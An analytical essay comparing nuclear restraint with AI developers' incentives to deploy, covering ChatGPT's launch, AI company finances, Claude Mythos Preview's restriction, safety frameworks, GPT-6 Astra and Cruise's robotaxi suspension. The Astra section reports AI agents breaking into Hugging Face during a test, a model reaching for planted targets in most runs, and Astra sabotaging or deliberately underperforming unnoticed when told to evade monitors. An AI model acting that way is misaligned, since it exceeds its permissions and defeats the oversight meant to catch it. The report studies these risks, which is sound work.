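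Leaders may also think differently from voters. In a study that Goddard and Larkin cite, Reid Pauly found that officials who took part in Cold War war games worried about retaliation and about getting a reputation for warmongering.

Goddard and Larkin object that survey researchers have lumped different causes together. A threat can deter because the damage would be terrible or because the enemy is likely to carry it out, and a change in technology may raise one of these while lowering the other. People with moral objections may oppose nuclear weapons as such or only the killing of civilians. Leaders and activists also argue over which norm applies, and surveys that treat norms as fixed rules miss this. Goddard and Larkin illustrate these differences with precise, low-yield nuclear weapons. The American B61-12 bomb has a minimum yield of 0.3 kilotons and may land within five metres of its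 target.

| What prevents use | Effect of more precise weapons on the chance of use |
|---|---|
| The high cost of nuclear war | May raise it, because each strike does less damage |
| The credibility of nuclear threats | May lower it, because enemies believe the threats |
| A taboo on all nuclear weapons | No change |
| The norm against killing civilians | May raise it, because fewer civilians die |
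| Argument over which norm applies | Could go either way |

These predictions come from theory, and nobody has yet tested them in a war, but they show why the cause of past restraint matters for forecasts. If leaders held back because the weapons were crude, better weapons could end the restraint without anyone becoming more reckless.

### How much of premise 1 survives

Premise 1 fails if it means that leaders held back only because they expected a nuclear reply. Eisenhower worried about one, and the JASON report described one in detail, but there were other reasons for restraint in both cases. The premise does better if it covers every kind of incentive for self-restraint. In all three wars, a nuclear strike would have caused serious political damage and carried some risk of a wider war, while offering little advantage on the battlefield.

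The small military gain expected from nuclear weapons explains more of their non-use than talk of deterrence suggests. It explains most about Vietnam, a good deal about the fighting inside Korea, and probably something about Ukraine. It cannot explain everything, because in May 1953 the generals expected great military benefits from atomic attacks outside Korea, but Eisenhower still hesitated.

This somewhat strengthens the original argument about AI. In the deployment inequality, when the gain *G* is small, even a modest loss *c* is enough to stop a decision-maker. An ally's anger can deter a leader who expects little from a nuclear strike, but a company that expects a large profit needs a much stronger reason to hold back. The nuclear record has few examples of leaders giving up something they badly wanted. The closest is the spring of 1953, when pressure from allies and fear of a wider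 war were enough to prevent nuclear use. However, they had to restrain leaders for only a few months before the armistice removed the temptation.

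## The release of ChatGPT: what developers gain by deploying

According to Premise 2, whoever deploys a capable AI system gains profit or an advantage over rivals. The months around November 2022 offer a rough test, because three companies had similar chatbots, and OpenAI released its chatbot while Google and Anthropic held theirs back. All three chatbots ran on large language models, which are trained on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, and could write fluent answers that were sometimes false.

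### Google and Anthropic wait

Google had announced LaMDA, its language model for dialogue, in 2021 but had not opened it to the public. At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. According to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, chief executive Sundar Pichai and AI head Jeff Dean replied that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk". They worried about answers that sounded right but were badly wrong.

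Google also had less to gain than a start-up. It earns most of its money from advertising, much of it next to search results, and people who get a direct answer have less reason to click on anything. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, makes this point in TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*. Google's position in 2022 was a little like Eisenhower's when he considered using nuclear weapons inside Korea, because both had a modest amount to gain and a reputation to protect.

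Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, had an early version of Claude in 2022. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company held Claude back for fear of starting an arms race that would leave too little time for safety work. He called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). Amodei was speaking more than three years later and has an interest in making his company look careful. Still, if his account is right, Anthropic gave up something it wanted, which leaders in the nuclear cases rarely had to do.

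### OpenAI releases, and the others hurry

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that more than a million people had signed up within five days. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023.

By 22 December Google was "in panic mode", according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022), which summarised New York Times reporting. Google's managers feared people would use ChatGPT instead of Google Search, and they greatly expanded the company's own chatbot work. Fortune (2023) reported on 1 February that Google had asked one AI team in an internal memo to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT". In public, a spokesperson still said Google was testing its technology internally to make sure it was helpful and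 safe.

Google's incentives had changed since November, although its technology hardly had. As TheWrap's article explains, a company that kept waiting for the perfect business model could now lose the market. Releasing a chatbot had also become less risky, because ChatGPT would draw the early criticism and people would learn from it to be sceptical of chatbots' answers.

The deployment inequality from the first section can include this change. It assumed that a developer who did not deploy got nothing. If waiting instead brings a loss *L*, deployment looks worthwhile when

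(1 − *q*)*G* + *q*(*g* − *c*) > −*L*.

With the earlier numbers (*G* = 10, *g* = 4, *c* = 100) and no loss from waiting, the developer goes ahead if the chance of misalignment is below about 9%. If waiting means a loss of 10, the threshold rises to about 19%, so the developer accepts about twice the risk even though it is no greedier and no less worried about disaster.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. A day later, Microsoft showed a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. In Google's advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, but a telescope in Chile had taken one in 2004. Bing made errors in its launch demonstration, and some users who tested it got argumentative or "unhinged" replies, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft responded by limiting the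 length of conversations.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value that Wednesday. Its chairman, John Hennessy, said the following week that mistakes like Bard's were the reason Google had hesitated.

| Company | Decision | What it gained | What it lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Released ChatGPT in November 2022 | An estimated 100 million monthly users by January; about $10 billion in backing from Microsoft | Some credibility, as users found errors |
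| Microsoft | Launched a Bing chatbot in February 2023 | A brief rise of about 3% in its share price | Some credibility, after Bing's errors and hostile replies |
| Google | Kept LaMDA back, then announced Bard in February 2023 | A few months without public chatbot failures | About $100 billion in market value in a day; its apparent lead in AI |
| Anthropic | Kept Claude back until March 2023 | More time for safety work | An early lead in the market |

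The comparison does not isolate the effect of release. Google had a search business to protect, Anthropic was small, and Microsoft had been investing in OpenAI since 2019, so ChatGPT was not the only reason for the new money. Release also did not guarantee success. Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta released a public demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and withdrew it after three days because it produced convincing nonsense.

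In the autumn of 2022, two companies thought they had good enough reasons to wait before releasing a chatbot, but both had released one by the end of March 2023. If Anthropic hoped to prevent a race by waiting, it delayed the race by a few months at most, because OpenAI had not agreed to wait.

### Revenue, capital, experience and standing

Deployment can pay in at least four ways, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

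Revenue is the easiest gain to measure. Anthropic took in $16,956 million in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the $1,382 million of a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before.

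Premise 2 is too simple when it refers to profit, because deployment has reliably brought the leading companies only sales and investors' belief that profits will follow. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the one before. It mainly blamed $5.0 billion of computing power bought at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. Without the charitable charges and stock-based pay, it was still profitable, with a margin of 15%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI had a much larger operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

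That belief supplies the capital to train the next model. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. The sale raised a record $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). The shares closed their first day up 17%, at $97.17 (AP, *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record*, 2026).

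An AI company can raise some money without releasing anything. Anthropic raised $580 million in the spring of 2022, when it had no product on sale. But the flotation raised about 140 times as much, and investors would be very unlikely to put that much into a company with no customers.

Developers also learn from their users. OpenAI said at the launch that it wanted feedback on ChatGPT's strengths and weaknesses. Millions of people try things that a few hundred testers would not think of, and their conversations and ratings can help train later models if the company's terms allow it. It is hard for outsiders to judge how large this benefit is. OpenAI had a large head start in users but has not kept its lead. Its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier, while Anthropic's third-quarter sales were equivalent to about $68 billion a year. The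 two companies may calculate these figures differently, but Landymore also says that Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI.

Standing with governments is the least certain gain. In May 2023, the White House invited the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss the risks of AI. By then, all four companies had chatbots in public use or supplied the technology for them. Officials are more likely to consult a company whose product their voters and departments already use.

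But wide use can also bring developers into conflict with governments. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let its models be used for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August and that a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic still had a record flotation two months later, which suggests that an AI company can lose favour with one government and still do very well from its other customers.

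Using a nuclear weapon in war could never produce the first two of these gains. A strike brings in no subscription revenue, and no state funds its next weapon by selling investors a share of the proceeds from the last one. Governments pay companies to build warheads and missiles whether or not anyone fires them.

Experience is a partial exception, because American teams learned from closely studying the damage at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. After 1945, though, the nuclear states could learn most of what they wanted from test explosions. AI developers can also test in private, but they learn much less that way than from use by millions of customers. A nuclear strike might also raise a state's standing somewhat if it won a war or frightened other countries, but American officials in 1953 expected a strike to damage their country's standing and cause the temporary collapse of NATO.

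The gains also differ in timing. A nuclear strike would bring its military benefit once, and each further strike on the same target would be worth less. AI revenue arrives every month and depends on new releases. Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026 to customer discounts and lower prices on new model versions, according to Nolan's report on the quarter. Sources told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI's sales had stalled largely because its newest model, GPT-6.2, disappointed customers. A leader who decides against using nuclear weapons in one crisis may not face that choice again for years, whereas an AI company has to decide whether to release each new model.

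### How spending commitments make delay expensive

AI companies have to arrange data centres and chips long before they know how many customers they will have. Amodei explained at a conference in December 2025 that if Anthropic buys too little computing power, its customers go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may not earn enough to pay for it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

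Some of these contracts are much harder to leave than others. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the terms of the largest ones, taken from the company's share prospectus, and Rijo gives a later figure for Google.

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
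| Amazon | $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to May 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft never delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice, after fixed periods that end in early 2027 |

The agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft set minimum payments that Anthropic owes "regardless of actual usage". Together they come to about $276 billion.

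Such bills make delaying a release more expensive, because the company owes the money even if it waits. Take a company that earns $100 in a quarter and spends $55 of it on computing, about the ratio Zinner gives for Anthropic in the first half of 2026. If the company can hand back the computing power, a quarter without sales costs it the $45 it would have kept. If it must pay anyway, the same quarter costs it the full $100. The fixed commitment therefore more than doubles *L* in the inequality above.

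The example exaggerates, because a company that delays one model can keep selling its older ones. It can also use idle computers for research, including safety research. But it stands to lose customers who leave for a better model elsewhere, and most of Anthropic's customers can leave easily. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many contracts let them cut back or stop with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic told investors that to meet its commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." Four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter level would total about $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due.

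By reducing a developer's revenue, a delay could also make it harder to borrow just when the developer needs more money. Google has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion of further financing, but part of the agreement depends on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google may defer the money if Anthropic misses its targets. Anthropic says it has always exceeded them.

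Anthropic could probably still afford to hold a model back for several months, though a rival with less cash and larger losses would find it harder. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice the next year's commitments, and it raised most of its $81 billion after that. Amodei says the company plans for growth near the bottom tenth of what it expects. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders also keep extensive control through a special class of shares. Outside shareholders therefore cannot simply order a release.

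### Evidence that deployment can fail to pay

Google's parent company lost $100 billion in market value after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard included a false statement about a telescope. The loss is weaker evidence than it seems that the market severely punishes careless AI companies. Reuters (2023) attributed the fall both to the error and to a Google event that "failed to dazzle", which fed worries that the company was losing ground to Microsoft. Bard was also open only to selected testers at the time, so the loss followed an advertisement more than a deployment.

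Nobody knows how much of the $100 billion loss came from the error and how much from fear that Google was falling behind. If it was mostly the error, markets reward caution. If it was mostly the fear, Alphabet lost the money partly because it had waited, and the lesson for other developers is to release sooner. Google opened Bard to the public six weeks later, which fits the second reading better. Alphabet's shares had fallen by 40% in 2022 and risen by 15% in the first weeks of 2023, according to RTÉ's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard gets answer wrong*. By the middle of May they were above their price before the advertisement, so the loss did not last.

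A different objection is that companies can now benefit from a model without selling it. Anthropic states in its prospectus that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Mowshowitz reads the document as a plan to use AI to develop better AI faster, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. A company with such a model might keep it in-house for months and still pull ahead.

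This weakens the link between profit and public release, but it gives little reason to expect developers to hold back. Under Carlsmith's definition, a company has already deployed a system that writes its code and runs its experiments, because the system has real influence. Anthropic warns that a misaligned model in that position could introduce flaws into the company's systems or into the training of later models. Outsiders would also find internal deployment harder to notice than a public release. Anthropic later restricted access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. A developer that declines to sell a system gives up revenue but can keep much of the research advantage.

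Developers also have a more principled reply. OpenAI has argued since at least early 2023 that releasing systems gradually, while they are still weak, is safer than perfecting them in secret and releasing something very powerful all at once. Users find faults early, when they do little damage, and society has time to adapt. Bing's strange replies, for example, appeared mostly in long conversations, which Microsoft had not tested enough. Users found the problem within days, and Microsoft shortened the conversations.

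In the yearly hazard *r* × *q* × *s*, gradual release raises *r*, the number of deployments. It is meant to lower *q*, the chance that a system is dangerously misaligned, and *s*, the chance that people fail to correct it in time. That can be a good trade while mistakes are easy to see and reverse. The argument also favors what the companies would like to do anyway, which is a reason to check it carefully but doesn't make it wrong. Gradual release would help little with a system that deceives its testers, because early users would probably miss its faults too.

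## Claude Mythos Preview and the safety frameworks: when developers hold back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model more capable than any it had sold, but did not put it on general sale. That decision is the best evidence against premise 2, because the model was ready to use and customers would have paid for it. The strength of this evidence depends on which danger worried Anthropic and how long the company held the model back.

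### Why Anthropic restricted the model

Anthropic explained the decision in the model's system card, the safety document that AI companies publish with a new model. In tests, Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Because this skill is as useful to attackers as to defenders, Anthropic gave the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive work. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reported that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities and that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare.

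The founding partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to WaveSpeed's *What is Claude Mythos Preview*. Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic. About 40 critical infrastructure operators also got access, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*.

Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that its decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy is the company's framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic had checked the model against thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, and had concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It restricted the model because of the risk of hacking, which none of those thresholds covered.

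The lost revenue is hard to estimate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead. Partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), five times the price of Claude Opus 4.7 according to Claude Fast. Nobody knows how many ordinary customers would have paid that much, or whether Anthropic had the computers to serve them. It was short of computing power that summer, so selling Mythos Preview widely might have meant selling less of something else. The company could also afford to wait, since it was making an operating profit.

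Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's systems. Anthropic had never before arranged such a review ahead of internal use. Under Carlsmith's definition of deployment, which includes use inside a company, Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview that day. The later restriction protected the public from hackers who might misuse the model. It did much less to address the risk that the model itself was misaligned, which Anthropic rated very low but higher than for its earlier models.

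### How quickly comparable models went on sale

By 1 May, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found that OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert hacking tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to gentic.news' *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos in Enterprise Cyber Attack Tests, AISI Finds* (2026). Each also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in three attempts out of ten. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the same attack in six attempts out of ten. The newer version also succeeded in three out of ten attempts on an industrial control system that GPT-5.5 could not break into. Anthropic still had a lead, but it was too small to delay attackers.

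By June Anthropic had put its next model, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called it the best model the public could use. Sales may have been interrupted, since Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, mentions that the US government pulled the model that month. Its successor, Fable 5.1, went on general sale on 1 September at $10 and $50 per million tokens, less than half of what the Mythos partners had paid.

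Fable 5.1 is the same model as the restricted Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Fable 5.1 refuses high-risk requests about hacking and the life sciences or passes them to an older model, while vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.1 with looser limits. Anthropic can therefore sell most of the model's abilities and withhold the few it worries about. This restraint costs Anthropic much less revenue than withholding the whole model would, because it gives up only the customers who want the dangerous abilities.

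OpenAI had tried something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that could write passable paragraphs. In February it published a small version and withheld the largest, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released bigger versions in stages and the full model in November, after two computer science graduates had published their own copy. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz contrasts the vague worry about GPT-2, which turned out to be harmless, with the specific flaws that Mythos Preview could exploit. OpenAI also had no chatbot business in 2019, so it lost little revenue by waiting nine months.

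### What a safety framework promises

Companies have also tried to decide in advance when they will hold back. A typical safety framework lists the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards required for each. The company promises to delay the model if those safeguards are not ready.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic's safeguards at that level include automatic filters on dangerous requests, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and protection against model theft.

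The promise to delay is the part of a safety framework that matters for incentives. In the deployment inequality, a developer weighs the gain *G* against the possible harm each time it has a new model. Under a framework, the developer commits, while *G* is still small or distant, to delay any model that crosses a threshold without weighing the two again. This makes a difference only if the company keeps its promise when *G* has become large.

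Anthropic made the strictest version of this promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, the day its staff began using Mythos Preview. The timing may be a coincidence, and even the old policy might not have required a delay, because Anthropic judged the model's catastrophic risk to be low.

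### What companies plan to do if a rival goes ahead

Competition was part of the reason for the change. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic makes the same argument in the new policy, writing that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

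Its main competitors had already allowed for this problem. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework warned that the company's adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework two months later. It may lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that this has happened and publicly announce the change. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

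OpenAI's clause is more demanding because it sets conditions that outsiders can check. Google DeepMind's clause is closer to a warning that the whole plan is conditional. Neither company promises to hold back for as long as the danger lasts if other developers don't.

Anthropic instead sets out what it will do in particular situations:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
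| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The case in the last row matters most for premise 2, but Anthropic's list omits it. The promise in the first row holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the list does not cover. It had made its freedom to do so explicit in version 3.1 of the policy, which took effect five days before it announced Mythos Preview.

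The delays in the first two rows apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or that double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not meet this definition, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. In July 2026 it clarified that AI that greatly speeds up research would not meet the definition if overall progress stayed steady or slowed. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, but the clarification also means it must delay in fewer situations.

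Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. The latter view goes too far, since Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview only six weeks after rewriting the policy. But Anthropic was free to decide otherwise, so outsiders cannot rely on companies to make such decisions.

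The argument that a lone pause achieves nothing is also stronger for some dangers than for others. If a hacker can already use one company's model to break into hospitals, a second model of the same quality adds fairly little to the threat. But each misaligned model adds a separate chance of disaster. In the yearly hazard *r* × *q* × *s*, a second company's deployment adds to *r* whatever the first company has done. A rival's carelessness is therefore a poor reason to deploy a system that may be misaligned.

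### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had "Critical" hacking ability as defined in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's immediate response was to pause internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and to begin monitoring all of the model's work as an agent for dangerous actions.

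OpenAI had another reason to be careful, because its AI agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It restarted the largest of these on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

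By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. In one expert test, the model built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a web page file. In another, it combined several previously unknown flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, found a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI still chose the stricter label, which brought extra work.

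A Critical rating does not forbid release. The framework requires safeguards during development as well as before launch, and OpenAI itself decides whether they reduce the risk of severe harm enough. It prepared for two dangers:

- **Misuse by people.** OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added filters that watch for hacking, and limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a test built to trick it, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, which is why OpenAI adds other layers.
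- **Unauthorised action by the model.** Automated monitors read the model's reasoning and stop suspicious work. OpenAI also planted tempting targets in a test based on the Hugging Face break-in. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first raised the alarm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reported that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed or deliberately do badly on a test. Six days later, OpenAI added a warning to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable everywhere.

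The AI Security Institute published its own results on 1 December. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network that security specialists had reviewed, with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of GPT-6 Astra, broke into the network in all 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*).

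The AI Security Institute switched off the models' hacking safeguards for these tests. Its report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), warns that the results therefore do not describe the models as the public uses them. The test network also had no human defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. Even so, the institute thought the results supported the Critical rating. GPT-6 Astra had by then been on sale for three months, so a great deal depended on its safeguards.

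Both Astra and Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems. In April, Anthropic treated this as a reason to keep Mythos Preview off the market. In September, OpenAI treated it as a reason to improve Astra's safeguards and delay its release by a few weeks. Those safeguards may justify the different decision, as may the five months defenders had had to repair their software using Mythos Preview. But OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to release Astra even without the better safeguards or the repairs.

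### Whether the restraint would last under pressure

On the more hopeful reading, these companies gave up something valuable because they were worried about other people. Anthropic had no obligation to restrict Mythos Preview. OpenAI stopped training runs, which are expensive to interrupt, and accepted a rating that made its launch harder. These decisions don't fit the simple view that developers release whatever is profitable.

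Restraint may also help AI developers recruit. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then tend to take more interest in the practice. He has an obvious interest in telling this story, but it is plausible in an industry where a few hundred researchers are very hard to replace. If he is right, the value of a good reputation gives AI developers an incentive to restrain themselves, a little like the one T. V. Paul finds among nuclear states.

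The less hopeful reading is that developers hold back only while they are ahead and the harm is easy to see. A company with the best model has little reason to worry about losing customers while it waits, but waiting costs more once a rival catches up. With the numbers used earlier for the deployment inequality, a developer that estimates a 12% chance of serious harm will hold a model back if waiting costs nothing and release it if waiting costs more than 2.7.

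Once OpenAI had built a model that could hack about as well as Mythos Preview, Anthropic had one less reason to withhold its own. A rival's progress had the opposite effect with nuclear weapons, since the Soviet Union's bombs gave American leaders a new reason not to use theirs.

The visibility of the harm seems to have mattered at least as much as the lead. A working attack on a web browser is hard to dispute, and testers can count how many a model produces. OpenAI paused training after its agents had broken into a real company's systems. Signs of misalignment are much easier to explain away. Anthropic acknowledges in the Mythos Preview system card that its judgments rely increasingly on subjective impressions, and that it discovered some oversights late in its evaluation. It still used the model internally, and OpenAI released Astra despite finding it harder to monitor.

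The evidence so far fits the less hopeful reading better, with one recent exception. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the delay will last six weeks, mainly to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking, and that Amodei may extend it in January.

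This case is harder to dismiss than Mythos Preview. OpenAI already had GPT-6.2 Astra on the market, and Anthropic had just sold shares to the public and had heavy computing bills. But OpenAI's sales had stalled, Anthropic could keep selling its existing models, and the danger was again hacking. A company might also spend about six weeks on extra testing anyway. If Anthropic extends the delay while a rival is taking its customers, that would be much stronger evidence that a developer can hold back when it has a lot to lose.

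## Robotaxi suspensions and liability law: making the deployer bear the harm

OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in 2026 were voluntary. Consequences that careless developers could not escape would restrain them more dependably. Premise 3 is that such developers escape most of the consequences, because the harm from a dangerous system falls mainly on other people. This is largely untrue of driverless taxis. California has suspended two robotaxi companies within weeks of their cars behaving dangerously.

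### Cruise's collision and what it left out

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman on a crosswalk in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. (The DMV is the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the state's permits for driverless cars.)

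Engineers hired by Cruise traced the second movement to a classification error. The software had tracked the woman correctly but classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. Cruise published this finding with the law firm Quinn Emanuel's review of how the company had dealt with officials.

More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials the next day, but nobody from Cruise mentioned it at those meetings. The lawyers found that staff had meant to play the full video instead of describing what happened. In three meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing all of it. The lawyers did not think the evidence established an intent to mislead. In the DMV's harsher account, the footage it saw ended at the car's first stop, it learned about the rest from another government agency, and it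 received the full video ten days after the meeting.

Cruise's written report to the federal road safety regulator also omitted the dragging. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company accepted responsibility in November 2024 for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to influence an investigation. It agreed to a $500,000 fine and three years of conditions, and prosecutors could revive the charge if it broke them.

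The California DMV had acted much sooner, suspending Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the collision on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. Cruise then stopped driving in all its cities. Its chief executive and other senior managers left, and it laid off about a quarter of its workforce, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*.

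The suspension hurt Cruise far more than the fines because it stopped the company's business. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise faced a possible $1.5 million penalty in California over the alleged cover-up and had offered to pay $75,000. *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development* (Wessling, 2024) puts the company's 2023 loss at $3.48 billion.

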